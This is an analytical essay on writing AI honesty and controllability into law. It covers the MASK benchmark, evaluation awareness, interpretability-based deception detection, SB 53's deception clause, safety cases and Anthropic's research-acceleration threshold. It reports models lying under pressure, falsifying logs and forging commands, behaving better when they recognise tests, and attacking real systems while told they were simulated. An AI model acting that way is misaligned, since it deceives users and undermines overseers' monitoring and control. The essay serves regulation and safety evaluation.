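In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) distinguish a model's capabilities (its knowledge and intellectual abilities) from its propensities (how it tends to act under particular conditions). A single success proves that a model has an ability, but a tendency is a rate that can change with the situation. For example, the same model might tell customers the truth in a shop's chat window but falsify a test log when it can't finish a programming task.

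A standard on tendencies therefore has to cover situations that nobody tested. Suppose 99.9% of a model's conversations resemble the tests, and the model never lies in those but lies in 5% of the rest. It then lies in 1 of every 20,000 conversations. At a billion conversations a day, that is 50,000 lies a day, and more tests of the same kind would not reveal any of them.

The most important untested situations are those in which a model could misbehave and succeed. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) calls these "dangerous inputs". Testers can't safely create a real one, because a model that failed the test would cause the harm. They have to measure how often the model misbehaves where failure is harmless, then argue, without being able to test this directly, that its good behavior will carry over to dangerous inputs.

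### What honesty and control would mean in law

Accuracy, honesty and controllability each need a different measurement. A model is accurate if what it says is true, and honest if it says what it believes. A model that has learned the wrong date for a battle and repeats it is inaccurate but honest. If it has learned the right date and gives another one to mislead someone, it is lying. A model is controllable if it accepts correction, shutdown and limits from the people responsible for it.

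| Property | What testers could record | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of answers that match a trusted key | Experts dispute some answers |
| Honesty | Share of statements that contradict the model's own belief | Finding out what the model believes |
| Accepting correction | How often a corrected behavior returns | It may return only in new situations |
| Accepting shutdown | Time from a stop command until all activity ends | A model may stop during routine work but not when more is at stake |
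| Accepting limits | Share of runs with an action outside written permissions | Permissions rarely cover every possible action |

Shutdown is probably the easiest of these to test. Testers could send stop commands at random moments while an agent works. If it obeyed every one of 3,000 independent commands, the rule of three would put its disobedience rate below 0.1% for commands and tasks of that kind. A regulator could also require a shutdown mechanism that works without the model's cooperation, as British nuclear regulators wanted a separate system where software alone was not reliable enough.

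### How MASK tests honesty

Many supposed tests of honesty measure accuracy, so a model can improve its score by learning more facts even if it lies as often as before. Ren and colleagues, at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, built MASK to measure the two separately. They keep 500 of its 1,500 examples private to detect models that have merely adapted to the public ones. Each example concerns a known fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020.

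1. The researchers put the model in a situation that rewards a false statement, such as writing publicity for someone whom the truth would embarrass.
2. They ask about the same fact three times in a neutral way. For yes-or-no facts, they add two indirect questions. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief.
3. Another AI model works out which answer each reply amounts to, and a program compares the statement made under pressure with the belief.

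A statement counts as a lie if it differs from what the model believes. Evasive replies do not count, and neither do statements on matters where the model has no consistent belief. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), which uses the benchmark, lists six kinds of pressure, including requests to invent statistics, to continue a draft that contains falsehoods and to stand by an earlier false claim.

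Ren and colleagues tested 30 models from early 2025 or earlier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Grok 2 in 63.0%. No model in their main comparison was clearly honest in more than 46% of cases, because many replies were evasive. These models are now old, so the figures are better evidence that the method can distinguish between models than evidence of how often current models lie.

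Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The scoring may explain part of the negative correlation with honesty, because smaller models answer the neutral questions less consistently, and a model without a consistent belief can't lie under MASK's definition. Even so, the result is a good reason not to assume that a more knowledgeable model is more honest.

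The grading is good enough for research but not for a strict legal limit. When Ren and colleagues labeled 150 examples by hand, they agreed with the automatic result 86.4% of the time. After removing the pressure, they also asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, and its answers matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases. If a law allowed lies in at most 5% of cases, grading errors alone could cause an honest model to fail, because the human and automatic labels disagreed in 13.6% of cases. People could check every reply the software marked as a lie, and a sample of the rest for lies it missed.

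A drafter would have to settle three other matters before using a test like this.

- A model that evades every question never lies, so the law would also need a limit on evasions.
- MASK counts only false statements. A model can mislead someone by leaving out an important fact and still pass.
- In some examples, the company using the model privately gives it the facts and encourages it to tell the user something else. A model that lies here is following instructions, and an honest one is disobeying them. A law that required both honesty and obedience would have to specify which comes first.

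The instructions a model is given also affect its honesty score. When Ren and colleagues told two older Llama models to be honest, the models' scores rose by roughly 12 and 9 percentage points. Testers should therefore use the instructions that the model will have when it is deployed.

### The proposal for truthfulness standards

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) made the first full proposal for standards on AI lying and advised against relying on honesty alone. There was no agreed way to determine what an AI system believes, and a developer that wanted its system to lie could make the system's beliefs hard to read. A product made of many connected systems could also mislead users without any part contradicting its own beliefs, if one part sincerely repeated a falsehood supplied by another.

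Evans and colleagues also feared "strategic delusion", in which a model rewarded both for honesty and for stating a useful falsehood may learn to believe the falsehood. MASK would score such a model as honest but inaccurate, so a regulator would need to look at both the honesty and accuracy scores.

They proposed instead that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods". To qualify, a statement only has to be unacceptably likely to be false, because the people who check it may not know the truth themselves. But it counts as negligent only if contemporary AI could feasibly have recognized the problem, because no system can know everything. Suppose a model tells someone that a drug is safe to take with alcohol. The statement is negligent if the model had been given the drug's warning label, but not if the manufacturer had hidden the danger from everyone.

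Under this standard, a court doesn't need proof that the model intended to deceive or that anyone suffered harm. The standard also becomes stricter as AI improves, even if the law doesn't change. Evans and colleagues suggested that some institutions could certify systems and others could judge disputed statements. The developer would be responsible for a system that didn't reliably aim at the truth, and anyone who instructed a system to lie would be responsible for that lie.

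Their own main objection is that someone has to decide what is true. A government could use that power for censorship or propaganda, and even an honest institution could preserve today's mistakes. They therefore wanted to target only egregious untruths, to let AI systems propose unconventional theories, and to keep past rulings from binding later ones too strongly. That last safeguard would make it harder for developers to predict what the institution would accept.

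A standard aimed at preventing loss of control could avoid most of this problem by covering only what a model says about its own actions. For example, evaluators can usually check a log to find out whether an agent deleted a file, and that question isn't political.

### When the model recognizes the test

Tests of tendencies are weaker evidence if the model knows that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) reports that frontier models often do. The benchmark, written with researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, contains transcripts of tests that developers currently use and transcripts of ordinary use. It measures how well a model can tell the two apart and how easily models can recognize a particular test. A regulator could use the second measurement to reject tests that are too easy to recognize. MASK tries to avoid this problem by using handwritten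 prompts, because invented names such as "ABC Company" can reveal that nobody will act on the answer.

Recognizing a test doesn't bias the results if the model behaves the same way regardless. If it behaves better when it recognizes a test, only the tests it didn't recognize are good evidence about ordinary use. Suppose such a model passes 1,000 independent tests, which would put an upper bound of 0.3% on its failure rate if they all counted. If it recognized 800 of them, only the other 200 count, and the bound rises to 1.5%.

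This can make training look more successful than it was. In the invented example below, a developer trains a model not to break rules covertly, for instance by hiding that it left part of a task undone. The developer runs 1,000 tests before the training and 1,000 after.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized tests | 300 | 800 |
| Violations in recognized tests | 2 | 0 |
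| Unrecognized tests | 700 | 200 |
| Violations in unrecognized tests | 98 | 10 |
| Overall violation rate | 10% | 1% |
| Violation rate in unrecognized tests | 14% | 5% |

The overall rate fell tenfold, but the rate in unrecognized tests fell by less than a factor of three, so the training helped much less than the overall rate suggests. Even the 5% may be a poor estimate for real use, because the tests that the model still fails to recognize may differ from the others. Testers would also struggle to fill in the table. A model sometimes writes in its reasoning that it suspects a test, but a model that doesn't write this may still suspect one.

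A safe model may also fail a test because it believes the situation isn't real and acts more recklessly than it otherwise would. That belief is dangerous when it is wrong. The Anthropic models that attacked real systems in July 2026 had been told they were in a simulation.

Testers can measure part of the effect by running the same scenarios with and without clear signs of a test. The formula for uplift trials gives about 2,300 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in violations from 1% to 2%. A standard could limit the difference in violation rates between the two versions. But a small difference would be reassuring only if the model didn't recognize the disguised version as a test, because a model that recognized both would behave the same way in both.

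### Looking inside the model

Testers can also study the model's internal activity. Until recently, developers relied heavily on the reasoning that a model writes down before it answers. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives two signs that this written reasoning is becoming less dependable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

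Interpretability researchers try to understand the numbers a model computes internally. In one method, Anthropic trains Claude to translate these numbers into ordinary language, and the company believes its methods make dishonest reasoning easier to detect. Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in December 2026, reports that such tools inform the company's production monitors but are not reliable enough to be a primary defense. The team has shifted from trying to explain models completely to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe a similar shift in their team at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

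Even an accurate detector would be hard to use as a legal test, because serious deception is presumably rare. Suppose a detector flags 95% of deceptive replies and only 1% of honest ones, and one reply in 10,000 is deceptive. In a million replies, it would flag 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and 9,999 honest ones, so about one flag in 106 would be correct. Such flags would be poor grounds for a fine, though they could still help investigators decide which transcripts to read first.

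The 95% is also hard to establish because testers need examples they know are deceptive. They can train a model to deceive, but a model that learned to deceive in some other way might look different inside. For now, a regulator could count internal evidence of deception against a model that passed its behavioral tests, but shouldn't clear a model because such evidence is missing.

### The deceptive-conduct clause in SB 53

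California's SB 53 already contains a rule about a model's conduct, which covers models that deceive their developer to subvert its monitoring. The deception must materially increase catastrophic risk and, according to the California State Assembly's analysis, must also happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Each part of the rule limits what it can measure.

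The clause covers only deception of the developer, so a model could lie to many users without causing a reportable incident of this kind. Most of the lies that MASK elicits would fall outside the clause even if they happened in real use.

Without the exclusion for evaluations, the developers that searched hardest for deception would have the most incidents to report. But the exclusion also means that a developer can find strong evidence of deception before a release and not have to report it as an incident. The exclusion appears not to cover deception that emerges during a test of something else. The Hugging Face attack, for example, took place during a test of hacking ability.

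The condition about risk is the hardest to apply. Two investigators could agree that an agent had falsified a log to hide unfinished work but disagree about whether this made a catastrophe materially more likely. They might also disagree about whether the agent falsified the log "to subvert" monitoring or made a mistake. Evans and colleagues tried to avoid such questions by judging the statement rather than the reason for it. A legislator could do the same by requiring a report whenever a model's account of its actions differs from an independent log and the difference hides a prohibited action. Developers would have to report more minor events, but they would argue less about which ones qualified.

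### The superintelligence bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much stricter federal law in September 2026. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways. One covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The other covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by undermining the US government. The bill would ban developing or deploying either kind, and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set clear rules.

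Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders cited the Hugging Face attack when announcing the bill. The attack was alarming because of what the agents chose to do, but both definitions depend on what a system can do. They would make a highly capable model illegal even if it always obeyed its operators, but would allow a weaker one that often deceived them. One argument for limiting abilities is that if nobody can verify the tendencies of a very capable system, this may be the only limit a regulator can check.

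The definitions would still be hard to apply. The first doesn't specify whether "human" means an average person or an expert, or how many tasks make a broad range. Models already outscore expert virologists on one test, so whether any existing system qualifies might depend on how strictly the definition is read. Developers would also struggle to show that nobody could easily modify a model to qualify, just as testers struggle to prove that a model lacks an ability.

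Nobody can run the second definition as a test. A regulator would have to divide it into smaller abilities, such as breaking into protected computers or persuading officials, and decide which combination was too much. The bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits. Each trait would need its own test and limit, and legislators would have to decide whether it was an ability or a tendency.

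### Why the Model Spec is hard to score

OpenAI relies more on judgement in its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 2026) explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new version is organized around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

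Parts of OpenAI's Model Spec could become tests that compare a model's behavior with the rules. For example, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a new section that requires models to support oversight, correction and shutdown. Models should also treat the side effects of their actions as real, even when a task looks like a simulation, unless someone explicitly instructs them otherwise.

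Other parts of the Spec have no obvious answer key. In one example, a user might later regret sending an angry email. The model may help the user reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as the user's decision. One grader might find a short warning helpful, and another might find it paternalistic. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach what to do in difficult cases. In tests made from such examples, high overall agreement would hide disagreement on the difficult cases. If graders agree on every easy case but only half of the hard ones, and 90% of cases are easy, they will agree 95% of the time overall.

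OpenAI has also said that the Spec goes beyond directly measurable behavior and includes commitments about its training intentions and the limits on how it deploys models. A company can reasonably train its models on principles that are hard to score, because it can revise the training when it dislikes the results. But a regulator that wants to block a release needs a violation that others can verify.

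### Behaviors that a standard could cover now

Four narrow behaviors can already be measured well enough for a performance standard, if the law specifies the tasks and the tools the model can use.

| Behavior | Possible measure | Answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting its own actions truthfully | Share of runs in which the agent's account contradicts what it did | A log that the agent can't edit |
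| Stopping on command | Share of runs in which all activity ends within a set time | Records from the computers it uses |
| Staying within permissions | Share of runs with a prohibited action | A written list of permissions and the access log |
| Not lying about settled facts under pressure | MASK's lie rate, with a separate limit on evasions | The model's own neutral answers, with human checks |

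False reports may be the best place to start, because they can hide the other failures and have been common enough to count. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack found forged commands in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. At that rate, reviewing 42 similar transcripts chosen at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one forgery. To show a rate below 0.1%, testers would again need about 3,000 runs without a forgery. Those runs should include impossible tasks, since an agent that can do its work honestly has little reason to falsify the record.

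A regulator would need direct access to the model for these tests. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But outsiders who see only a developer's report can judge the developer's reasoning but can't measure how often its model misbehaves.

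Passing all four tests would not show that a model would accept shutdown when it could successfully resist. The tests could still stop developers from releasing models with known faults. Anthropic attributed its July incidents, and a later one during testing by the AI Security Institute, partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. It had already described both tendencies in the reports it published with earlier models, but no law set a limit on either.

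## Setting the pass mark and deciding who bears the doubt

Suppose a law allows an AI agent to falsify its record in no more than 1% of runs, and testers check this with 300 runs. The failure rate they observe is only an estimate of the true rate. Unless the law specifies how to treat the error in that estimate, two regulators could apply the same limit to the same results and reach opposite decisions.

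### Two readings of one limit

One regulator might compare the observed failure rate with a 1% limit, so a model passes with up to three failures in 300 runs. Another might require the 95% upper confidence bound to be below 1%, which allows no failures in 300 runs by the rule of three.

Under the first reading, a model with a true failure rate of 2%, twice the limit, has about a 15% chance of passing with three or fewer failures. Under the second, a model with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, passes only if all 300 runs are clean. The chance of that is 0.995^300, or 22%, so the model fails the test about 78% of the time. More runs reduce both errors, as long as the runs are independent.

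| Runs | What must be at or below 1% | Failures allowed | Chance that a 2% model passes | Chance that a 0.5% model fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Observed rate | 3 | 15% | 7% |
| 300 | Upper bound | 0 | 0.2% | 78% |
| 3,000 | Observed rate | 30 | Below 0.01% | 0.02% |
| 3,000 | Upper bound | 20 | Almost zero | 8% |

Models close to the limit remain hard to judge. A model with a true rate of 0.9% complies with the law, but with 3,000 runs it fails the upper-bound test about nine times in ten. Giving it an 80% chance of passing would take about 59,000 runs.

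### Guard bands

Factories face the same problem when they measure a product against a limit. Suppose a steel rod may be at most 100 mm long, and the gauge's readings vary around the true length with a standard deviation of 0.05 mm. If the factory accepts every reading up to 100 mm, a rod very slightly over the limit passes almost half the time. To cut that chance to 5%, it must reject readings above 99.92 mm, because 1.645 × 0.05 is about 0.08. Specialists in metrology, the science of measurement, call this 0.08 mm margin a guard band.

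The upper-bound rule puts a guard band below the 1% limit. With 300 runs, the band takes up the whole limit, since even one failure is too many. With 3,000 runs, the highest failure rate that passes is 0.67%, so the band is a third of a percentage point. With 59,000 runs, it is 0.07 points. A developer can therefore pay for more tests to narrow the band or build a model whose failure rate is further below the limit.

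A guard band can also protect the firm. A regulator who wants 95% confidence that a model exceeds the 1% limit would need to see at least seven failures in 300 runs, an observed rate of 2.3%.

These calculations cover only random error. If the grading software misses a fifth of all failures, an observed rate of 0.9% corresponds to a true rate of about 1.1%, and running more tests with the same software won't reveal the mistake. Testers have to estimate how many failures the software misses and then correct the observed rate or widen the guard band.

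### How the costs of error set the evidence

The usual 95% confidence level is a convention that doesn't account for how harmful each kind of mistake would be. A regulator can do better by comparing the expected loss from approving a model with the expected loss from refusing it.

Let q be the probability, given all the evidence, that the model meets the standard. Approval is a mistake with probability 1 − q, and refusal is a mistake with probability q. Approval therefore has the lower expected cost when

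q ÷ (1 − q) > cost of a false pass ÷ cost of a false fail

The left side is the odds, after the test, that the model meets the standard. They equal the odds before the test multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely the result is from a model that meets the standard as from one that doesn't. If the odds start even and a false pass is 100 times as bad as a false fail, the likelihood ratio must exceed 100, which makes q about 99%. A ratio of 10 is enough if the regulator already thinks the odds are 10 to 1 in favor of safety, but the ratio must reach 1,000 if the odds are 10 to 1 against.

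Kaur gives a formula that converts such a ratio into a number of test prompts. If an unacceptable model responds harmfully to 1% of prompts and an acceptable one to 0.5%, about 915 prompts without a harmful response favor the acceptable model by 100 to 1. If the rates are 0.001% and 0.0005%, reaching the same ratio takes about 920,000 prompts.

A test can continue after a failure. In the first case, the worse model is twice as likely to give a harmful response, so one such response halves the odds in favor of the better model, and about 138 more clean prompts restore them. One failure in 520 prompts still favors the better model by almost 7 to 1, about half the odds from a clean result. When the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, however, one failure in 520 prompts favors the worse model by about 1.5 to 1. A regulator who treats every failure alike would discard some of this evidence.

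The cost ratio is hard to justify because it depends partly on the same weak risk estimates that make a risk threshold difficult to set. Suppose that releasing a model that breaches the standard creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of $1 trillion in damage, and that wrongly delaying a good model costs $10 million. The expected cost of the release is $1 billion, so the ratio is 100. If the chance of disaster is really 1 in 100,000, the ratio is only 1. The legislature could still write down the ratio it chooses, which would let people argue about the assumption openly.

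### Who has to prove what

In the test with 300 runs and a 1% limit, a result of one to six failures proves neither compliance nor a violation at 95% confidence. A model with a true failure rate of 2% gets such a result about 60% of the time. Any of these results would keep the model off the market if the developer has to prove that it is safe, but would allow it on the market if the regulator has to prove that it is dangerous.

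A drug company has to show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, while for most consumer goods the government has to show that a product is dangerous before it can force a recall. Who has to prove the case affects how much evidence exists. A developer that has to prove safety has a reason to pay for large tests, since small ones rarely provide enough evidence. If the regulator has to prove danger, the developer gains from testing as little as possible, and the developer holds most of the data the regulator needs.

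If the law moves the burden of proof to the developer, it also needs to specify how strong the proof must be. Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than false. That standard corresponds to a ratio of 1 in the cost formula, which treats a false pass as no worse than a false fail. Under it, a developer could win approval for a model with a 49% chance of breaching the limit. For catastrophic risks, it would make more sense to require much stronger proof of safety, with a lower standard for harms that a recall could quickly stop.

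### Safety cases

Few developers could meet such a burden with a single test. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes that they instead present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting. Six British industries already use safety cases. The AI developer writes the case, and an evaluator such as a regulator decides whether it shows that the probability of catastrophe over a fixed period is below an agreed level, for example 0.1%.

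The developer first describes the whole system, including its monitoring software and human reviewers, and lists the outcomes that must not happen. It then defends its assumptions about the setting, such as that nobody can steal the model. Finally, it argues that each part of the system is unlikely to cause one of the listed outcomes, alone or combined with other parts. It can argue that the AI can't cause the harm, that safeguards would stop the harm, that the AI could cause it but reliably won't, or that trustworthy AI advisers have judged the AI safe. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely more on the later arguments in this list as AI gets more powerful, and they think strong arguments that scale to very capable systems will need further research.

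An argument with many premises can be weaker than it looks. The standard argument that an AI is incapable of causing harm has six, one of which is that the testers were about as good as real attackers at finding ways to misuse it. If each premise is 95% likely to hold, given that the others do, the probability that all six hold is 0.95^6, or about 74%. For that probability to reach 99%, each premise would have to be about 99.8% likely. If any premise is false, the argument no longer shows that the model is safe, though the model may still be safe.

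Developers also choose what goes into the safety case. Clymer and colleagues therefore want evaluators to review it alongside a "risk case" that argues the system is dangerous, as a prosecutor opposes a defense lawyer. Auditors would keep checking the safety case after release and withdraw approval if new evidence undermined it.

### How retesting inflates false passes

A developer that fails a test can try again, and each new attempt raises its chance of passing at least once, even if the model hasn't improved. If passing requires only an observed rate of 1% or less over 300 runs, a model with a true rate of 2% passes about 15% of the time on the first attempt. With five attempts on fresh sets of tasks, its chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.85^5, or about 56%, and with ten it is about 80%.

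The stricter upper-bound rule slows this down but doesn't prevent it. A model exactly at the 1% limit has a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure, but about a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts. Testing ten nearly identical versions and submitting the best has much the same effect.

The simplest remedy is to count every attempt and combine the results. Five sets of 300 runs then become one test of 1,500, which a model with a 2% failure rate will almost certainly fail. The regulator could also decide in advance how many attempts to allow and make each one harder. For example, allowing five attempts with a 1% chance of error each keeps the total chance of error at or below 5%, but each attempt then needs 459 clean runs instead of 299. A developer that has fixed its model deserves a new test but should have to show what it changed.

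Requiring a model to pass multiple tests can also be unfair to developers. If a model must pass 20 separate tests under the lenient rule, and its true failure rate on each is 0.5%, it has about a 74% chance of failing at least one by bad luck.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

In November 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether it had crossed a threshold of its own when the measurements were close to the line. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, because faster progress could bring every other danger sooner. One way to cross it is to have models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other has two main conditions:

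- Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has sustained without that help over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that a substantial part of this doubling comes from automating research, not from more staff or computing power.

Doubling the rate means making two years of normal progress in one. If more computing power and better algorithms together normally gave a ninefold improvement a year, a doubled rate would give an 81-fold one.

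In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but by less than a factor of two. METR read the private version and calculated from its figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that the models had not.

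METR also spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks, compared with their pace from March 2024 to October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) report on this work.

| Analysis | Speed-up |
|---|---|
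| Main analysis of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about the difficulty of tasks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other companies' models | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement of most of the team | About 2 times |

The main estimate, 1.9, is just below the threshold. If Anthropic had to prove that it was below the threshold, it would fail, because the interval extends to 2.8. The regulator would also fail if it had to prove that Anthropic was above the threshold, because the interval starts at 1.5. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or assumptions, so the real uncertainty is larger.

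The cause of the speed-up is even less certain. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the increase. The policy requires only that a substantial contribution from AI be plausible. If it required AI to do all the doubling, a total speed-up of exactly 2 times would fall short, because AI alone would have raised the rate to only about 1.8 times its earlier level. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from the public version of METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

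On 10 November, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, in its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

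A good reason to let expectations count is that a developer may not notice an acceleration until afterward. Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that this had previously happened to it. If a developer needs six months of results to confirm that the pace of progress has doubled, it will have made a year's worth of normal progress by then.

The formula for weighing the two errors also supports deciding early. Crossing this threshold leads to extra security, monitoring and outside review, so a false alarm does fairly little harm. If missing a real acceleration would be ten times as bad as a false alarm, Anthropic should act once the probability that it has crossed the threshold exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. METR's view that a crossing was plausible in July might then have been enough. If crossing the threshold blocked all further development, a false alarm would do much more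 harm, and the decision would need stronger evidence.

### What a regulator would need to check the judgement

Outsiders can't currently repeat METR's analysis. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers accelerate. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for carrying out the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

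A regulator could read the evidence without publishing it, but it would need a legal right to see it, since Anthropic could refuse METR's individual requests. The regulator would need every model's scores, including those of unreleased models, and the date most employees could first use each one. It would also need records of staff and computing power to separate the effect of AI from other causes. It should be able to run the models itself, because METR worked from Anthropic's records and neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

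The method of analysis matters as much as the data. Different assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. The regulator should therefore fix these choices before seeing the results. Two teams could then analyze the same data separately, and if they disagreed, the regulator would know that the method was still too loosely specified.

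Employees' impressions are a poor substitute for such data. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work, yet METR estimated that the models were improving only about twice as fast. These figures can differ because an employee can set up an experiment in an afternoon and still wait weeks for the training run. METR (2026) concluded that the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

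The reviewers should also be independent. Anthropic's policy bars outside reviewers with a financial interest in the company, but its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that AI companies give METR access to their models and let it use them for free. A public regulator would depend less on the companies' goodwill.

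Forecasts need a different kind of check because nobody can verify one when the developer makes it. Anthropic's filing doesn't specify which future models the company has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and METR could not disclose the company's forecasts. A regulator could require a developer to submit each forecast in confidence with a date and a probability, such as a 70% chance that the rate will reach twice the baseline by June, and could score many of them later. If only half of the events that a developer called 90% likely had happened, the regulator would have good reason to discount that developer's next forecast.

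## Writing the measurement method into law

Suppose a power station may emit at most 100 kilograms of sulfur dioxide an hour. It emits 60 kilograms an hour for 20 hours of the day and 250 for the other four. The daily average is about 92 kilograms an hour, so the station complies if inspectors average over a day but breaks the limit if they check every hour. The US Environmental Protection Agency settles such questions in its regulations, which include detailed methods for sampling the gas and calibrating the instruments. Western laws on frontier AI have no equivalent and leave most of the method, and usually the limit as well, to the developers.

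### Five places to put the method

| Where the method is written | Who decides | How fast it can change | What a court can review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Legislators | Usually years | Whether the developer complied and whether the law is constitutional |
| Agency rule | A regulator, usually after public consultation | Months to years | Also whether the regulator had the power to make the rule and gave adequate reasons |
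| Technical standard | Committees of experts, many from industry | Usually years | What the standard means, but rarely whether its technical choices are good |
| Code of practice | Experts and companies, working with a regulator | Months to a year | Whether the developer met the underlying law, with the code as evidence |
| Developer's own framework | The developer | Days to weeks | Whether the developer followed the framework and described it honestly |

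A statute that named a particular test would probably soon be out of date, even though legislators can move faster when they have to. The EU proposed and adopted its 2026 amendments to the AI Act in about eight months, but four frontier models came out during the Active Site trial.

A law can also refer to a technical standard without copying it. US federal agencies that do this must name a specific edition, which prevents a private committee from changing the law by revising its own document. But inspectors must then keep using the old edition until the agency approves a new one. For AI, they could have to keep using test questions that every new model answers correctly.

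### The European route, article by article

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and their instructions must declare that level and the metrics used to measure it (European Commission, *Article 15*). High-risk systems are a legal category that includes tools for screening job applicants, but not frontier models as such. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks, but it doesn't have to publish one or set a minimum score.

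The choice of metric can matter more than the score. If 50 of 1,000 applicants are suitable for a job, a tool that rejects everyone is 95% accurate. A regulator could object that this level of accuracy isn't appropriate, but would have no official metric to cite. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) try to connect the article's legal terms with machine-learning researchers' concepts, partly to help the people who will write these benchmarks.

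Article 40 gives harmonised technical standards legal weight. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request, and the Commission then lists them in the EU's Official Journal. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Standards, conformity assessment, certificates, registration*, a company that follows such a standard benefits from a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that it meets the legal duties the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

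The article covers general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems. However, the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the standards now being developed focus on high-risk systems, so frontier developers have no harmonised standard to follow. If certain conditions are met, *Article 41* allows the Commission to adopt its own "common specifications", which carry the same presumption and can also cover general-purpose models. The Commission could use them to set an official testing method without waiting for the standards bodies.

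That wait could be long. CEN and CENELEC, the two bodies leading the work, are late even with the standards for high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, gives their delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules, along with delays in setting up national authorities. The rules, including Article 15, now apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone systems, such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports that work on the standards is continuing. If the committees need this long for familiar subjects such as accuracy, a standard for measuring catastrophic risk will probably take longer.

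Article 55 is the most important provision for frontier models, and the postponement doesn't affect it. Since August 2025, providers of models with systemic risk have had to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", in the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. They must also document adversarial testing, such as red-team tests. The article doesn't specify a protocol or a score. It is also hard for a protocol to be both standardised and state of the art, because by the time enough testers have agreed on one, the best testers may be using something else.

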